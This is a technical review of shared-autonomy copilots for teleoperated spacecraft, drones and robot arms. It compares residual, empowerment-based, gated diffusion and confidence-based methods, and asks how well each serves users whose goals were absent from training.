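In the study with 12 people, every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. Some found it too aggressive in stabilizing the craft, which slowed the descent. The tolerance was 0.6 while a participant pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so letting go gave the copilot full control. A participant who wanted to coast had to press an extra key that meant "do nothing." If the participant's goal were absent from training, pausing would be risky, because the copilot would start flying toward an outcome rewarded in training.

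A second study, in which four people flew a real quadrotor, shows the role of the reward especially clearly. Each person had to land on a pad with the drone's camera facing one of four objects. The copilot received the pad's location but not the user's target object. The "general" part of its reward penalized distance from the pad, because approaching the pad helps every user regardless of which object they want to film. This holds only for users who want to land on the pad, and the experiment counted landing anywhere else as a crash.

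People rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with the copilot. They typically turned the camera first, then let the copilot fly. The tolerance was 1 whenever they pressed a key, so someone who wanted to land on the floor could have flown there by hand. But the drone would have headed back toward the pad whenever they released the keys.

*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) reanalyzed the Lunar Lander data to measure how much information users' commands carried about what the craft did next. This measure was lower where people performed better, because the copilot prevented crashes by "ignoring a large fraction of the user's commands." The relationship reversed when the researchers compared the commands with the final state of the episode instead. The copilot reduced users' influence over the next moment but increased their influence over how the flight ended, because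 it kept them from crashing. For a new goal, this trade-off is worthwhile only if the copilot still lets the user reach that goal.

### Leaving the goal out of the reward

Schaff and Walter's copilot adds a correction, called a residual, to whatever the user commands:

a = a_user + a_r

Training looks for the smallest average correction that keeps a general reward above a threshold:

minimize E[‖a_r‖] subject to J ≥ d

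Here ‖a_r‖ is the size of the correction, J is the expected total of the general reward, and d is the threshold. In Lunar Lander, the general reward penalizes crashing and leaving the screen, and slightly penalizes using fuel. It gives no reward for landing between the flags. The researchers used a goal reward only to train the experts that they then made laggy or noisy.

The objective needs to include both safety and small corrections, because a copilot trained only for safety could cancel every command and keep the vehicle still, and one trained only to keep corrections small would do nothing. With both, the best response to a safe command under this objective is to leave it unchanged, wherever the user is going. The user who wants to climb to the right would keep control as long as the climb was safe, whereas Reddy and colleagues' rule could block the same command for delaying a landing.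 Schaff and Walter give the example of a driver who decides to pull into a parking space that the copilot has no information about.

To solve the problem, the training procedure adjusts a weight λ, which rises when the reward is below the threshold and falls when it is above. The quantity it minimizes is

(1 / (1 + λ)) · E[‖a_r‖] + (λ / (1 + λ)) · L_reward

where L_reward decreases as the copilot earns more general reward. At λ = 1 the two terms count equally. At λ = 9 the size of the correction has a weight of only 10%. If the threshold is hard to reach, then, the preference for small corrections fades, and the result approaches a copilot that simply maximizes the general reward.

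### From landing to flying anywhere

Schaff and Walter tested this idea on a task the copilot had not trained for. The copilot had trained in Lunar Lander for 100 million steps with programs that imitated nine novices, switching among them at random. Sixteen people then used it for both Lunar Lander and Lunar Reacher, which involves flying to the top corners of the screen, something the copilot had not done in training. The copilot received no indication of which task the user was doing, and the researchers didn't retrain it for the new task or for any participant.

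For each task, people practiced for 10 episodes alone and 10 with a copilot, with the option of 10 more in each case. They then flew 20 test episodes with the learned copilot and 20 with the do-nothing placebo.

In Lunar Lander, people succeeded in about 90% of episodes with the copilot. Each of the 16 participants succeeded significantly more often with it than without it (p ≤ 0.00001 for each person). In Lunar Reacher, each participant also reached the targets significantly more often (p ≤ 0.004 for each person) with a copilot that had trained on landing. All 16 agreed that it made the new task easier and that it was more helpful and trustworthy than the placebo.

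This is strong evidence that help can carry over to a new kind of task, because the copilot consistently helped real people with a task that was absent from training. The training may also have been particularly suitable. The imitators landed between the flags in only 0.3% of episodes, with or without the copilot, so the copilot had little chance to learn to take people there and mostly practiced keeping a badly flown craft in the air.

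The new task was also favorable because the craft, its physics and the causes of failure were the same, and beginners in both tasks mainly need help to avoid crashing. The published results combine all target positions, so we can't tell whether people did as well in the corners, where a copilot that discouraged speed or closeness to the edge would interfere most.

### When stabilizing gets in the way

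In Drone Reacher, the same method gave very different results depending on which simulated user took part in training. Each figure below comes from 1,000 episodes.

| Copilot trained with | Laggy user: success, crashes, reward | Noisy user: success, crashes, reward |
|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 67.6%, 23.4%, −24 | 77.2%, 21.2%, −25 |
| Laggy user | 6.0%, 0.8%, −0.3 | 0.8%, 7.5%, −7.7 |
| Noisy user | 70.0%, 20.2%, −21 | 91.7%, 0.2%, 5.5 |
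| Imitators of 14 people | 68.6%, 20.0%, −21 | 86.8%, 0.2%, 5.9 |

The copilot that kept the laggy user from almost every target also gave that user the highest reward of any option. A designer who checked only the reward would have chosen it. The weight λ in the training procedure may explain this. A drone that responds late is hard to keep in the air, so λ may have risen until the size of the copilot's corrections hardly mattered.

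The copilot trained with imitators avoided this extreme, and Schaff and Walter used it for their study with people. Of 16 participants, 7 reached the target significantly more often with it and 11 crashed significantly less often. But participants commonly found that it overrode their commands in order to stabilize the drone, which led to more timeouts even on familiar goals.

The general reward is a likely reason. Besides penalties for crashing and leaving the area, it includes a term that encourages low speed and level flight, which the researchers added to help the copilot find safe behavior during training. This term doesn't depend on the user's goal, but it makes some goals harder to reach than others. A drone's rotors push along its own vertical axis, so it has to tilt to move sideways. If it holds its height, its sideways acceleration is g · tan θ, where g is gravity and θ is the tilt.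 Suppose a user wants to fly 30 m and stop, speeding up for half the distance and braking for the rest. Without air resistance, this takes 5.8 seconds at a tilt of 20° and 11.8 seconds at 5°. A copilot that reduces the tilt to 5° therefore doubles the time, which might not matter to someone inspecting a roof but would ruin an attempt to follow a cyclist, and it would make flying a loop impossible.

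"Don't crash" and "stay slow and level" are both goal-agnostic, but the first rules out only outcomes that almost nobody wants, while the second interferes with every goal that needs speed or tilt, including goals the user could reach safely.

A designer could drop the second instruction once it has served its purpose in training, or lower the threshold d so that the copilot needs to enforce it less often. But in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) object that choosing d requires a deep understanding of both the environment and the user. They reverse the problem and maximize reward while limiting how often the copilot may intervene. One version penalizes each intervention. Another allows a fixed number of interventions per episode, after which the machine executes every user command unchanged.

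Unlike the earlier rules, a budget guarantees that the copilot eventually stops intervening. With a budget of 100 interventions in a 1,000-step flight, at least 900 of the user's commands go through. But 100 steps of Lunar Lander last two seconds, which is long enough to turn the craft off course, and once the budget is spent, the copilot can't protect the user from a crash. Tan and colleagues tested their copilots with simulated users and a reward that included landing at the target, so the tests don't show how a budget works with a goal absent from training.

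### Rewarding control over outcomes

Another way to leave out the goal is to reward the copilot for increasing what the user is able to do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, base this on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions affect the future:

𝓔(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Here it links a sequence of actions A to the state S_T that follows it, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states a person can reach. Someone boxed in on all sides can reach only one position, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a robot moves a box and opens up eight positions, empowerment rises to 3 bits. The copilot's reward is then

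R = R_original + c · 𝓔

where R_original covers other requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts.

Du and colleagues first tested this in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. A robot could move the blocks but didn't know the person's goal. They compared it with robots that inferred the goal from a list of candidates. In one case, the list had two candidates, and neither was the true goal. The table gives success rates over 100 trials and, in parentheses, the average number of steps in successful trials.

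| Assistance | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, true goal on a short list | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Inference, true goal missing from a short list | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Inference, every position on the list | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

The experiment tested what happens when the person's goal is missing from the robot's list of possible goals, and the empowerment robot clearly did better than the robots with lists. Those robots failed by putting a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no further evidence about the goal, so both stayed stuck. The empowerment robot always left a path to the goal, though the person took longer to reach it. Listing every position as a possible goal didn't help either, so the problem was partly the robot's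 uncertainty about which goal was right.

The Lunar Lander study is weaker evidence about absent goals, because the copilot's reward also included landing at the user's site. Exact empowerment is slow to compute, so Du and colleagues estimated it by simulating 10 random flights from each state and measuring how widely their end points varied. Twenty people played 50 episodes with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the empowerment term. With the empowerment term, success rose from 17% to 33%, and people found the task easier. Their comments suggested that the empowerment copilot kept the craft steadier but gave them less control over the left and right thrusters. They rated control higher with empowerment (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

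When the empowerment weight c was too large, the copilot overrode people and hovered, sometimes preventing them from landing at all. Hovering preserves options that landing would end. Suppose a hovering craft has 5 bits of empowerment at each step and 500 steps remain, so hovering is worth 2,500c. If landing earns 100 points and ends the episode, the copilot should prefer to land only when c is below 0.04. If landing earns nothing because the reward omits that goal, any positive c favors hovering. An empowerment reward therefore discourages the copilot from helping with goals that close off other possibilities, much as a stability reward discourages it from helping with goals that need speed.

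Later work improved the method without removing this objection. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses "effective empowerment," which measures the influence of the actions a person takes rather than the most influence they could have. A neural network learns to estimate it from experience by predicting which future states follow from which actions. The tests used programs in place of human users. In grids with more blocks than Du and colleagues used, the older method did worse than a robot that moved at random, and the new one did much better. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the new method scored 91.3 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69.3 for random help and 5.1 for the older method. The gains in two other kitchens were smaller.

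The paper also proves a link between effective empowerment and the reward a person can expect:

√𝓔 ≤ (β / e) · J

J is the person's average reward, β measures how reliably they choose better actions, and e is about 2.718. Higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for J if the planning horizon is long enough. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states.

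That guarantee covers the average over possible goals, so it may not protect a user with one particular goal. If assistance raises success from 50% to 70% for nine equally likely goals and cuts it to 0% for the tenth, average success still rises to 63%. The paper gives the example of a family deciding to have a child, which limits where they can go on vacation. Nobody would want an assistant to prevent that choice to preserve their travel options.

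Effective empowerment also makes the copilot depend on the training user again. The copilot learns to amplify the actions that this user took, so it may give little help with an action that only a new goal requires. Ordinary empowerment avoids this dependence because it considers every possible action, but it is harder to compute.

*First Contact* uses a related objective to build a control interface from scratch. It maximizes the information that commands carry about the resulting changes of state, on the assumption that people give less random commands when an interface makes sense to them. Twelve people steered a cursor with a mouse whose directions the computer had rotated by an unknown angle. In under 30 minutes, the method usually settled on either no rotation or a half turn, which people could easily learn to reverse. It needed no goal or feedback, but the designers had to choose how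 far ahead to measure a command's effect. That choice still requires some knowledge of what people want, because a user who cares about the next half second needs a different setting from one who cares about the end of the flight.

Maximizing a user's empowerment can also harm people nearby. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues generated 400 small grids, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. Depending on what the assistant could do, maximizing the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of grids, compared with an assistant that acted at random. Inferring the user's goal instead reduced it in 49% to 96%. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective often fixed this but significantly reduced the user's reward. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues more broadly that the usual definition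 of empowerment ignores people's limited ability to plan, whether they attain their goals, and how to weigh several people's interests.

### A residual copilot for precise assembly

The most recent residual copilot applies the idea to real robots. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues trained copilots in simulation to help people mesh gears, thread a nut and insert a peg, all with clearances under a millimeter. They built a simulated user for training from less than five minutes of recorded control. The simulated user finds commands recorded in situations close to the current one and replays a short stretch of them, with some random variation.

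The copilots raised success on all three tasks, by up to 30% for the nut. Twelve novices tried the gears and the peg, and four experienced operators tried the nut. In simulation, the residual copilot raised an expert user's average progress on the nut from 0.61 to 0.74, where 1 means completion, while a diffusion copilot trained on successful runs lowered it to 0.28. The residual copilot slightly lowered the same expert's progress on the peg, from 0.99 to 0.93.

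The reward assumes a lot about what the user wants. Its success bonus requires the part to reach a predefined final position, to within 2.5 mm for the gear and the peg. Sha and colleagues call the rest of the reward goal-agnostic, but it penalizes tilting the robot's hand away from upright and gives credit for keeping the held part in line with where it belongs. These terms suit any vertical assembly task, but they work against a user who wants to tilt a gear to look at its teeth or set the peg down beside its hole. During peg insertion, the copilot also holds the hand centered above the peg and leaves the user to decide when to grasp, which is useful only if the user wants the peg.

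Sha and colleagues also trained the copilot on the assumption that people control the robot the same way with and without help, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Someone with a new goal would probably break this assumption quickly by pushing back when the copilot moved the hand the wrong way. The simulated user only replayed commands from people who were trying to complete the assembly, so the copilot never trained with anyone deliberately resisting it.

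## Intervening only when the user's action is worse for every goal

A copilot that evaluates every command against one goal will obstruct users who have a different goal. Interventional diffusion assistance, a method developed by McMahan and colleagues, executes the user's command unless the copilot's alternative is better for every goal in a set of possible goals.

The method starts with an expert program that is given the goal and learns the task by trial and error. The expert's value function, Q(s, a, g), estimates the total future reward if the machine takes action a in state s and the expert then continues toward goal g. The expert also supplies the demonstrations for a diffusion corrector of the kind Yoneda and colleagues designed. At every step, a gate chooses between the user's command and the corrector's version of it. Training takes about two days on one graphics card.

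For n candidate goals, the gate computes the copilot's advantage as

A = (1/n) · Σ sign[Q(s, a_copilot, g) − Q(s, a_user, g)]

Each candidate goal scores +1 if the copilot's action is better for it and −1 if the user's is, and A is the average of these scores. The gate executes the copilot's action only if A = 1, which means that action is better for every candidate. If it is better for only eight of nine landing sites, A is (8 − 1)/9 ≈ 0.78 and the gate executes the user's action. When the goals form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum in the average, and McMahan and colleagues approximate it with 1,000 sampled goals.

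### The argument for unseen goals

McMahan and colleagues write that the method "can generalize to goals not seen during the training process" because the gate never refers to a particular goal. Spelled out, the argument needs these steps:

1. The value function correctly compares the two actions for any goal, in whatever state the machine is in.
2. The candidate set includes the user's real goal.
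3. The gate replaces a command only when the copilot's action is better for every candidate.
4. Every replacement is therefore an improvement for the user's real goal, even though the gate doesn't know which goal that is.

The reasoning is valid, and the third step is true by design. The first step is approximate because the value estimates can be poor in unfamiliar states. The weakest step is the claim that the candidates include the user's real goal. A checklist published with the paper lists the assumption "that space of possible goals is known" among the limitations. The argument therefore covers goals absent from the copilot's training only if a designer can list them in advance and the value function can rate them.

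### Two landing pads and a user who wants to hover

Suppose the candidates are two landing pads, one on the left and one on the right, and the user wants to hover in the top right corner of the screen. The craft is halfway up. The user fires the main engine and steers right, which is correct for hovering. The copilot has trained on landings and proposes much less thrust. The values might look like this:

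| Action | Left pad | Right pad | Hovering (not a candidate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's command: climb to the right | 40 | 55 | 90 |
| Copilot's action: sink slowly | 70 | 75 | 30 |

Climbing wastes fuel and delays landing on either pad, so the copilot's action scores better for both. A is therefore (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the gate replaces the user's command even though it was correct. Repeating the command doesn't help, because the gate makes the same comparison at the next step. With a low forward diffusion ratio, the copilot might weaken the climb instead of replacing it with a descent, which would slow the user down but not stop them.

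If hovering were a third candidate, A would be (1 + 1 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33 and the command would go through. A strength of requiring unanimity is that this one candidate would be enough even against 1,000 pads, since A would be 999/1001, still below 1. But adding hovering would take more than entering a new position, because the expert behind the value function has only been rewarded for landing and would need new training before it could rate a hover.

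The gate can leave a user's command alone even when the real goal isn't on the list, because a listed goal may require the same action. Suppose a user wants to land midway between the two pads. Any push to the left or right suits the pad on that side, so the gate will leave most of the flight alone. But touching down between the pads is a failure for both of them, so any action that keeps the craft flying is better for both, and the gate may prevent the landing.

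In both examples, the gate intervenes when the user's command suits none of the listed goals. Such commands are the clearest sign of a new goal, but confused beginners also produce them, and the rule treats both cases alike. A gated copilot still changes fewer of the user's commands than an ungated one, which alters commands even when they suit a listed goal.

McMahan and colleagues did not test a case like the hovering user. Schaff and Walter's experiment, in which people flew to the top corners with a copilot trained on landing, would also be a suitable test for the gate.

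### What the guarantee promises

According to an abstract on the conference's website, the method can never perform worse than the user alone, so it "does not negatively impact human control." The theorem in the published paper is narrower. Under it, a user with the gate will do at least as well as alone if their actions are close to optimal, and at least as well as with the ungated copilot if their actions are close to the worst possible.

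For users in between, the proof gives a weaker bound:

J_gated ≥ J_user − w · R · (d / (1 − d))² · D

J is expected total reward, R is the gap between the highest and lowest reward for one step, and d is the discount on future reward. w is a weighted measure of how often the gate intervenes, and D is the average difference between the copilot's and the user's choice of actions. With a typical discount of 0.99, the squared term is 99² = 9,801. If w is 0.1 and D is 1, the bound allows a loss of 980R. But total rewards can't differ by more than R/(1 − 0.99) = 100R, so the bound rules out no possible loss. It is informative only when w times D is below about 0.01, which means the gate hardly ever intervenes.

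The guarantee for near-optimal users also depends on the user's goal being among the candidates. If it is, and the user's action is the best one for that goal, the gate leaves the action alone and performance stays the same. If the goal is missing, the gate can override an optimal user at every step, as in the hovering example.

The guarantee for very poor users has a gap even when the real goal is listed. A user who wants the left pad might push hard right by mistake. This is about the worst action for the left pad but a good one for the right pad, so the gate does not intervene. The proof assumes that it almost always would. One of its lemmas treats "the copilot's action is not better for every goal" as if it meant "the copilot's action is better for no goal." The guarantee is sound only for actions that are bad for all the candidate goals, such as letting the craft flip over.

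### Results on the Reacher arm

McMahan and colleagues tested the gate on the simulated two-joint arm with expert, noisy and laggy users. Targets appeared anywhere within reach, along a line 100 cm in front of the arm, or in the upper right quadrant. Each cell of the table gives targets hit per minute for those three layouts, in that order.

| Assistance | Expert user | Noisy user | Laggy user |
|---|---|---|---|
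| None | 18.8, 17.7, 19.05 | 1.6, 2.07, 2.07 | 8.5, 8.94, 8.38 |
| Diffusion copilot, always active | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.03 |
| Gated copilot | 18.8, 20.0, 19.7 | 3.3, 3.1, 3.6 | 8.7, 9.4, 9.2 |
| Gated, made-up goals | 18.0, 17.3, 18.5 | 2.9, 3.1, 2.9 | 8.5, 9.0, 8.4 |
| Gated, value function trained on five goals | 18.5, 18.5, 17.9 | 2.4, 2.7, 2.8 | 8.8, 9.5, 8.7 |

When targets could appear anywhere, the gate roughly doubled the noisy user's rate and preserved the expert's. The laggy user gained little. McMahan and colleagues note that lag delays the arm's arrival at a target but does little to prevent it.

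The bottom two variants each deal with a different kind of missing information. In the version with made-up goals, the gate has no list of possible target positions, so it uses the positions the arm might reach next as its candidates. The value function and the copilot had both trained on targets throughout the arm's reach, so this is not a held-out test.

The idea could still help with goals that really are absent. If the candidates include every position the arm could move to next, nearly any deliberate movement suits at least one of them. The gate should then block only movements that are bad wherever the user is going. But the value function must be able to rate those positions as goals. One trained on reaching can, but one trained on landing can't rate a point in midair.

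Nearly all the test targets were away from the five positions used to train the five-goal value function, so this version is a held-out test, though only of the gate. The noisy user still did better with assistance than alone in every layout, with 47% to 61% of the improvement that the full value function gave. A value function can therefore judge actions for target positions it never trained on, but it is considerably less useful than the full one.

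This evidence covers new positions within a familiar task. According to the published description, only the value function was changed, so the copilot's own demonstrations presumably still included the whole range of positions. All the test users wanted only to reach a target.

A further experiment varied the number of possible targets from 1 to 1,000. The gated copilot's performance fell slightly as the number rose, as expected, since each added target can block an intervention. If the copilot's action were better for each target 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would be better for all of them in 35% of cases with ten targets and about 0.003% with a hundred. The actual decline was small, probably because neighboring targets call for similar actions. A set that included many different kinds of tasks would block more interventions, which would protect more users with unusual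 goals but give everyone less help.

The comparison is fast enough to use with a large set of candidates. It took 3.1 milliseconds for 1,000 candidates and 11.7 milliseconds for 100,000, and a game running at 50 frames per second leaves 20 milliseconds per frame.

### Why the always-active copilot hit nothing

Without the gate, the diffusion copilot reduced even the expert's rate from almost 19 targets per minute to zero. The targets were hidden from the copilot, but its training had covered them, since its demonstrations came from an expert reaching for targets all over the arm's range. The drop is therefore not a failure on unfamiliar goals.

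McMahan and colleagues suggest that the copilot couldn't infer the precise target from the user's commands. One torque command fits many nearby targets, and the copilot fills in the fine detail from demonstrations aimed at all of them. A spacecraft can land a little off center and still be between the flags, but on the arm, the fine detail determines whether the fingertip hits the target.

The copilot's own noise may also have contributed. At the forward diffusion ratio used here, 0.2, the copilot adds noise with a spread of about 0.17 to each torque, assuming the usual noise schedule and a full torque of 1. The denoiser can remove only noise that makes a torque differ from those in the demonstrations. If experts used many different torques in the same state, depending on the target, most of the noisy torques will still resemble demonstrated ones.

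Tuning is another possible cause. McMahan and colleagues took the ratio of 0.2 from Yoneda and colleagues, who had chosen it for pushing a block. A lower ratio might have let the expert hit some targets, but it would also have helped the noisy user less.

Sun and colleagues report a similar total failure on another high-precision task, plugging in a charger. A diffusion copilot of the older design never succeeded under any of ten noise schedules, which they attribute to its sensitivity to the schedule. Their experiment was meant to show the advantages of a competing method. It used the same task in training and testing, so an absent goal doesn't explain the failure.

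Giving the copilot the target's position could show why it hits nothing with the arm. If it still hits nothing, the cause is precision or tuning. If it starts hitting targets, the cause was missing information about the goal. It would make sense to leave some targets out of training and measure the additional loss only after this test.

The same copilot became useful once the gate could reject its bad suggestions, but it is unclear how much the copilot itself contributes. Even random suggestions could help somewhat if a value function accepted only the improvements, and McMahan and colleagues report no comparison with random suggestions.

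### Eight people landing a spacecraft

The eight beginners who flew Lunar Lander alone and with the always-active copilot also each flew 90 episodes with the gated copilot. They flew each condition in blocks of 30 episodes, and an episode timed out after 30 seconds.

| Outcome | Alone | Always-active copilot | Gated copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the goal | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
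| Crashed or flew out of bounds | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

The gate almost eliminated timeouts and landings in the wrong place, but people crashed more than twice as often as with the always-active copilot, though still far less often than when flying alone. The success rate was significantly higher than in either other condition (p < 0.01). Assuming the test used one figure per person, a two-sided test of this type with eight people can reach p < 0.01 only if all eight improved.

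Participants found landing significantly easier with the gated copilot than with the always-active one. They also felt significantly more in control and felt that their inputs had more effect.

The always-active copilot may have been at a disadvantage because it ran at a ratio of 0.2, whereas Yoneda and colleagues used 0.4 for this game. The higher setting might have prevented more failures, but it would also have pulled harder toward familiar landing sites.

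The rule explains why there were no misplaced landings. To pull the user toward the wrong site, the system would have to replace commands that suit the right one, and the gate can't allow that while the right site is a candidate. All nine sites were in the known set, so the study tested the gate only where this argument holds. Testing a tenth site, left out of both the candidates and the value function's training, would show whether the protection holds when the user's goal isn't a candidate.

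The timing of the gate's interventions gives some reason for optimism. Most came at the start, when the game gives the craft a random shove, and near touchdown. Steadying the craft after the shove helps almost any user, including one who wants to hover, but help near the ground is more specific to landing at a listed site.

### Charging the copilot for each intervention

Besides the fixed budget per episode, Tan and colleagues tried limiting interventions with a penalty. The copilot loses λ points of reward whenever its action differs from the user's, so it learns to intervene only when the expected gain in reward exceeds λ.

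In a small grid example, a simulated person earned 10 points for reaching a target square and lost 10 for stepping into water. When the penalty for intervening was high, the assistant intervened only if the person was about to enter the water. As the penalty fell, it intervened in more squares to guide the person to the target. If the person wanted to reach a different square, the assistant would still keep them out of the water under a high penalty, but would lead them to the wrong square under a low one.

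The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards, so Tan and colleagues also built a copilot that adjusts it automatically, raising the penalty when it intervenes more often than a chosen rate and lowering the penalty when it intervenes less. This copilot intervened often whatever rate they chose, and they acknowledge that it can't serve a user who wants very little help. The copilot with a fixed penalty worked better. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it achieved a nearly optimal score while intervening in 21% of steps.

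McMahan and colleagues object that a penalty discourages necessary interventions as well as unnecessary ones. They also point out that the penalized copilot must be trained with a particular user's behavior, whereas they trained their gate once and used it with all eight people. Their comparison in Lunar Lander used simulated users. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, then the crash rate. The simple copilot is an ordinary neural network without diffusion.

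| Assistance | Expert user | Noisy user | Laggy user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 0% | 21%, 76% | 61%, 39% |
| Simple copilot, always active | 92%, 0% | 54%, 1.6% | 85%, 0.7% |
| Diffusion copilot, always active | 93.3%, 0.3% | 75%, 3% | 92%, 0.7% |
| Simple copilot with intervention penalty | 100%, 0% | 58%, 4% | 76%, 8% |
| Simple copilot with gate | 99%, 0% | 83%, 0.7% | 96%, 0% |
| Diffusion copilot with gate | 100%, 0% | 83%, 3.3% | 100%, 0% |

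The gate clearly beat the penalty for both impaired users. It also made the choice of copilot much less important. For the noisy user, the diffusion copilot was 21 percentage points better than the simple one when both were always active, but no better once both had the gate. This is further evidence that much of the benefit comes from the value function, so the range of goals it trained on may matter more than the copilot's demonstrations.

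The two methods fail differently when the user's goal was absent from training. A penalty accounts for how much worse a command is, but measures this by the outcomes rewarded in training. The gate checks many goals but ignores the size of the difference, so it will replace a command that is only a hundredth of a point worse for every candidate goal.

Neither group tested a combination of the two ideas, in which the copilot would intervene only when its action is better than the user's for every candidate goal by at least some margin. One step of climbing barely lowers the estimated value for a landing goal, because the value function assumes that the expert takes over immediately afterward. One more step of tipping over may lead to a crash. A suitable margin could let the hovering user climb and still prevent a crash, although it might also let a beginner drift slowly into danger.

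Tan and colleagues trained a separate copilot for each simulated user. They leave open whether their copilots would adapt to people who behave differently from the users in training, and whether the copilots would need to infer goals after all.

### Later comparisons

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) uses the gate as a baseline for BRACE, a system that, unlike the gate, infers the user's goal. BRACE keeps a probability for each goal in a known set and blends the user's command with an expert's. A neural network decides how much weight each command gets, based on those probabilities and nearby obstacles.

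| Test | No help | Gate | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor past obstacles, 12 people | 72.1% success | 92.5% success | 98.3% success |
| Reacher arm with three goals, simulated noisy user | 2.4 targets per minute | 3.7 targets per minute | 4.8 targets per minute |
| Placing a cube in one of three bins, simulated user | not reported | 68% success | 86% success |

These results confirm that a gate can help people in a second task but can be too cautious when several goals are plausible. It uses only the current command, so even after the user has spent several seconds heading for one of the three bins, it still intervenes only when the command is worse for all three.

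The baseline also differed from the original method, which has no intervention threshold. For the arm, Farhadi and colleagues gave the gate the same expert as BRACE and tuned a threshold to maximize targets per minute. If the tuning let the gate intervene when the user's action was worse for only a majority of the candidate goals, it would have removed the protection that unanimity provides.

BRACE would probably do worse than the original gate when the user's goal is missing from its set. In the cursor study, its arbitration weight rose from about 0.28 at the start of a movement to 0.74 as it became more certain of the goal. If it became certain of the wrong goal, the cursor would still move toward that goal at 0.74 − 0.26 = 48% of top speed while the user pulled straight back at full speed, assuming the user and the assistance have the same top speed. With the original gate, the user would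 have full control whenever pulling back suited at least one candidate goal. Farhadi and colleagues drew all their test goals from the known set, so they did not measure this difference.

McMahan and colleagues propose having the gate estimate how likely each goal is, so that it could ignore unlikely candidates. This should make it more helpful to users with listed goals. But when a user's goal is unlisted, the gate leaves their action alone only if there is a candidate for which that action is not worse, and discarding candidates leaves fewer that could prevent an intervention. If only one remained, the gate would evaluate every command against a single landing pad.

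## Recognizing an unfamiliar goal and handing back control

A copilot that only compares listed goals with one another will always select one as the best fit, even if the user wants none of them. Some researchers have therefore added a separate check on whether the user's behavior resembles anything in the copilot's training. If it doesn't, the copilot stops assisting and the user controls the machine manually. The user gets no help with the new goal, but doesn't have to counteract the copilot to reach it.

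### Checking whether any listed goal explains the commands

Zurek and colleagues give the robot a list of goals and skills, each with a cost function that scores paths. For reaching a cup, the cost could be the hand's distance from the cup, added up over every step. For each goal, the robot computes how much effort the user has wasted if that goal is what they want. This excess cost, E, is the cost of the path so far, plus the cost of the best way to finish from here, minus the cost of the best path from the start.

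The robot's "situational confidence" in a goal is approximately

c = t · k / (2E)

where t is the number of steps so far and k is the number of components in each command. The robot then assists toward the most probable goal with an arbitration weight of

β = 1 − 1/c if c is above 1, and β = 0 otherwise

Suppose the user has sent 20 commands with three components each. If E is 10, then c = 60/(2 × 10) = 3 and the robot has two thirds of the control. If E is 60, c is 0.5 and the user has full control.

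Unlike a goal's probability, the confidence c in it doesn't depend on how badly the other listed goals fit. Zurek and colleagues showed the difference with a simulated arm that followed the best path to an unlisted goal. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, so a robot that set β by probability would have left the user no control. Confidence in both listed goals stayed so low that β remained zero.

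The results were the same with 11 human participants. When they moved the arm to a listed goal, they pressed significantly fewer keys and made significantly smaller errors than without help, and did about as well as with ordinary blending. On the two unlisted tasks, where blending hindered them, they did about as well as without help. The robot could also learn a missing task from demonstrations. After five demonstrations of pouring, participants poured with significantly less effort than without help.

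One weakness is that c depends on the scale of the cost function. Doubling every cost doubles E and halves c, so the same commands can lead to strong help or none. A designer can choose a sensible scale for a simple distance, but the scale of a cost function learned by a neural network is harder to check.

### How SARI recognizes past behavior

*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) introduced a method that needs no list and no cost functions. Jonnavittula and colleagues later named it SARI, for Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction, and added error bounds and further user studies. The method relies on people repeating everyday tasks, such as opening the same refrigerator, so the robot can learn from the times they did the task by hand.

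SARI uses three neural networks. The first, an encoder, takes the arm's states and the user's commands since the start of the current task and compresses them into a few numbers that represent the task. It ignores the robot's own contribution because otherwise the robot could start moving toward the refrigerator and then treat that movement as evidence that the user wants the refrigerator.

The second network takes these numbers and the arm's current state and produces the assisting motion. The researchers train it together with the encoder on pieces of past recordings. The two networks predict the user's next command from the commands so far, and training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual commands. The robot therefore imitates this user's way of doing the task, including any detours.

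The third network, the discriminator, sets the arbitration weight β. Training it requires examples of both familiar and unfamiliar behavior, but the robot has recorded only the familiar kind. Jonnavittula and colleagues create the unfamiliar examples by applying a small simulated force to each recorded path, which changes its start, end and shape. The discriminator learns to distinguish the real recordings from the distorted ones. β rises toward 1 when the user's current behavior looks like a real recording, so the robot takes over much of the motion, and falls toward 0 when the behavior looks more like a distorted one.

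After each use, the robot adds the new recording to its data and retrains all three networks before a later use. The first few times someone opens a new drawer, they control the robot without assistance. After several repetitions, the robot treats the drawer as familiar and starts to help. In one of the studies, training took less than 10 minutes per model and did not require a graphics card.

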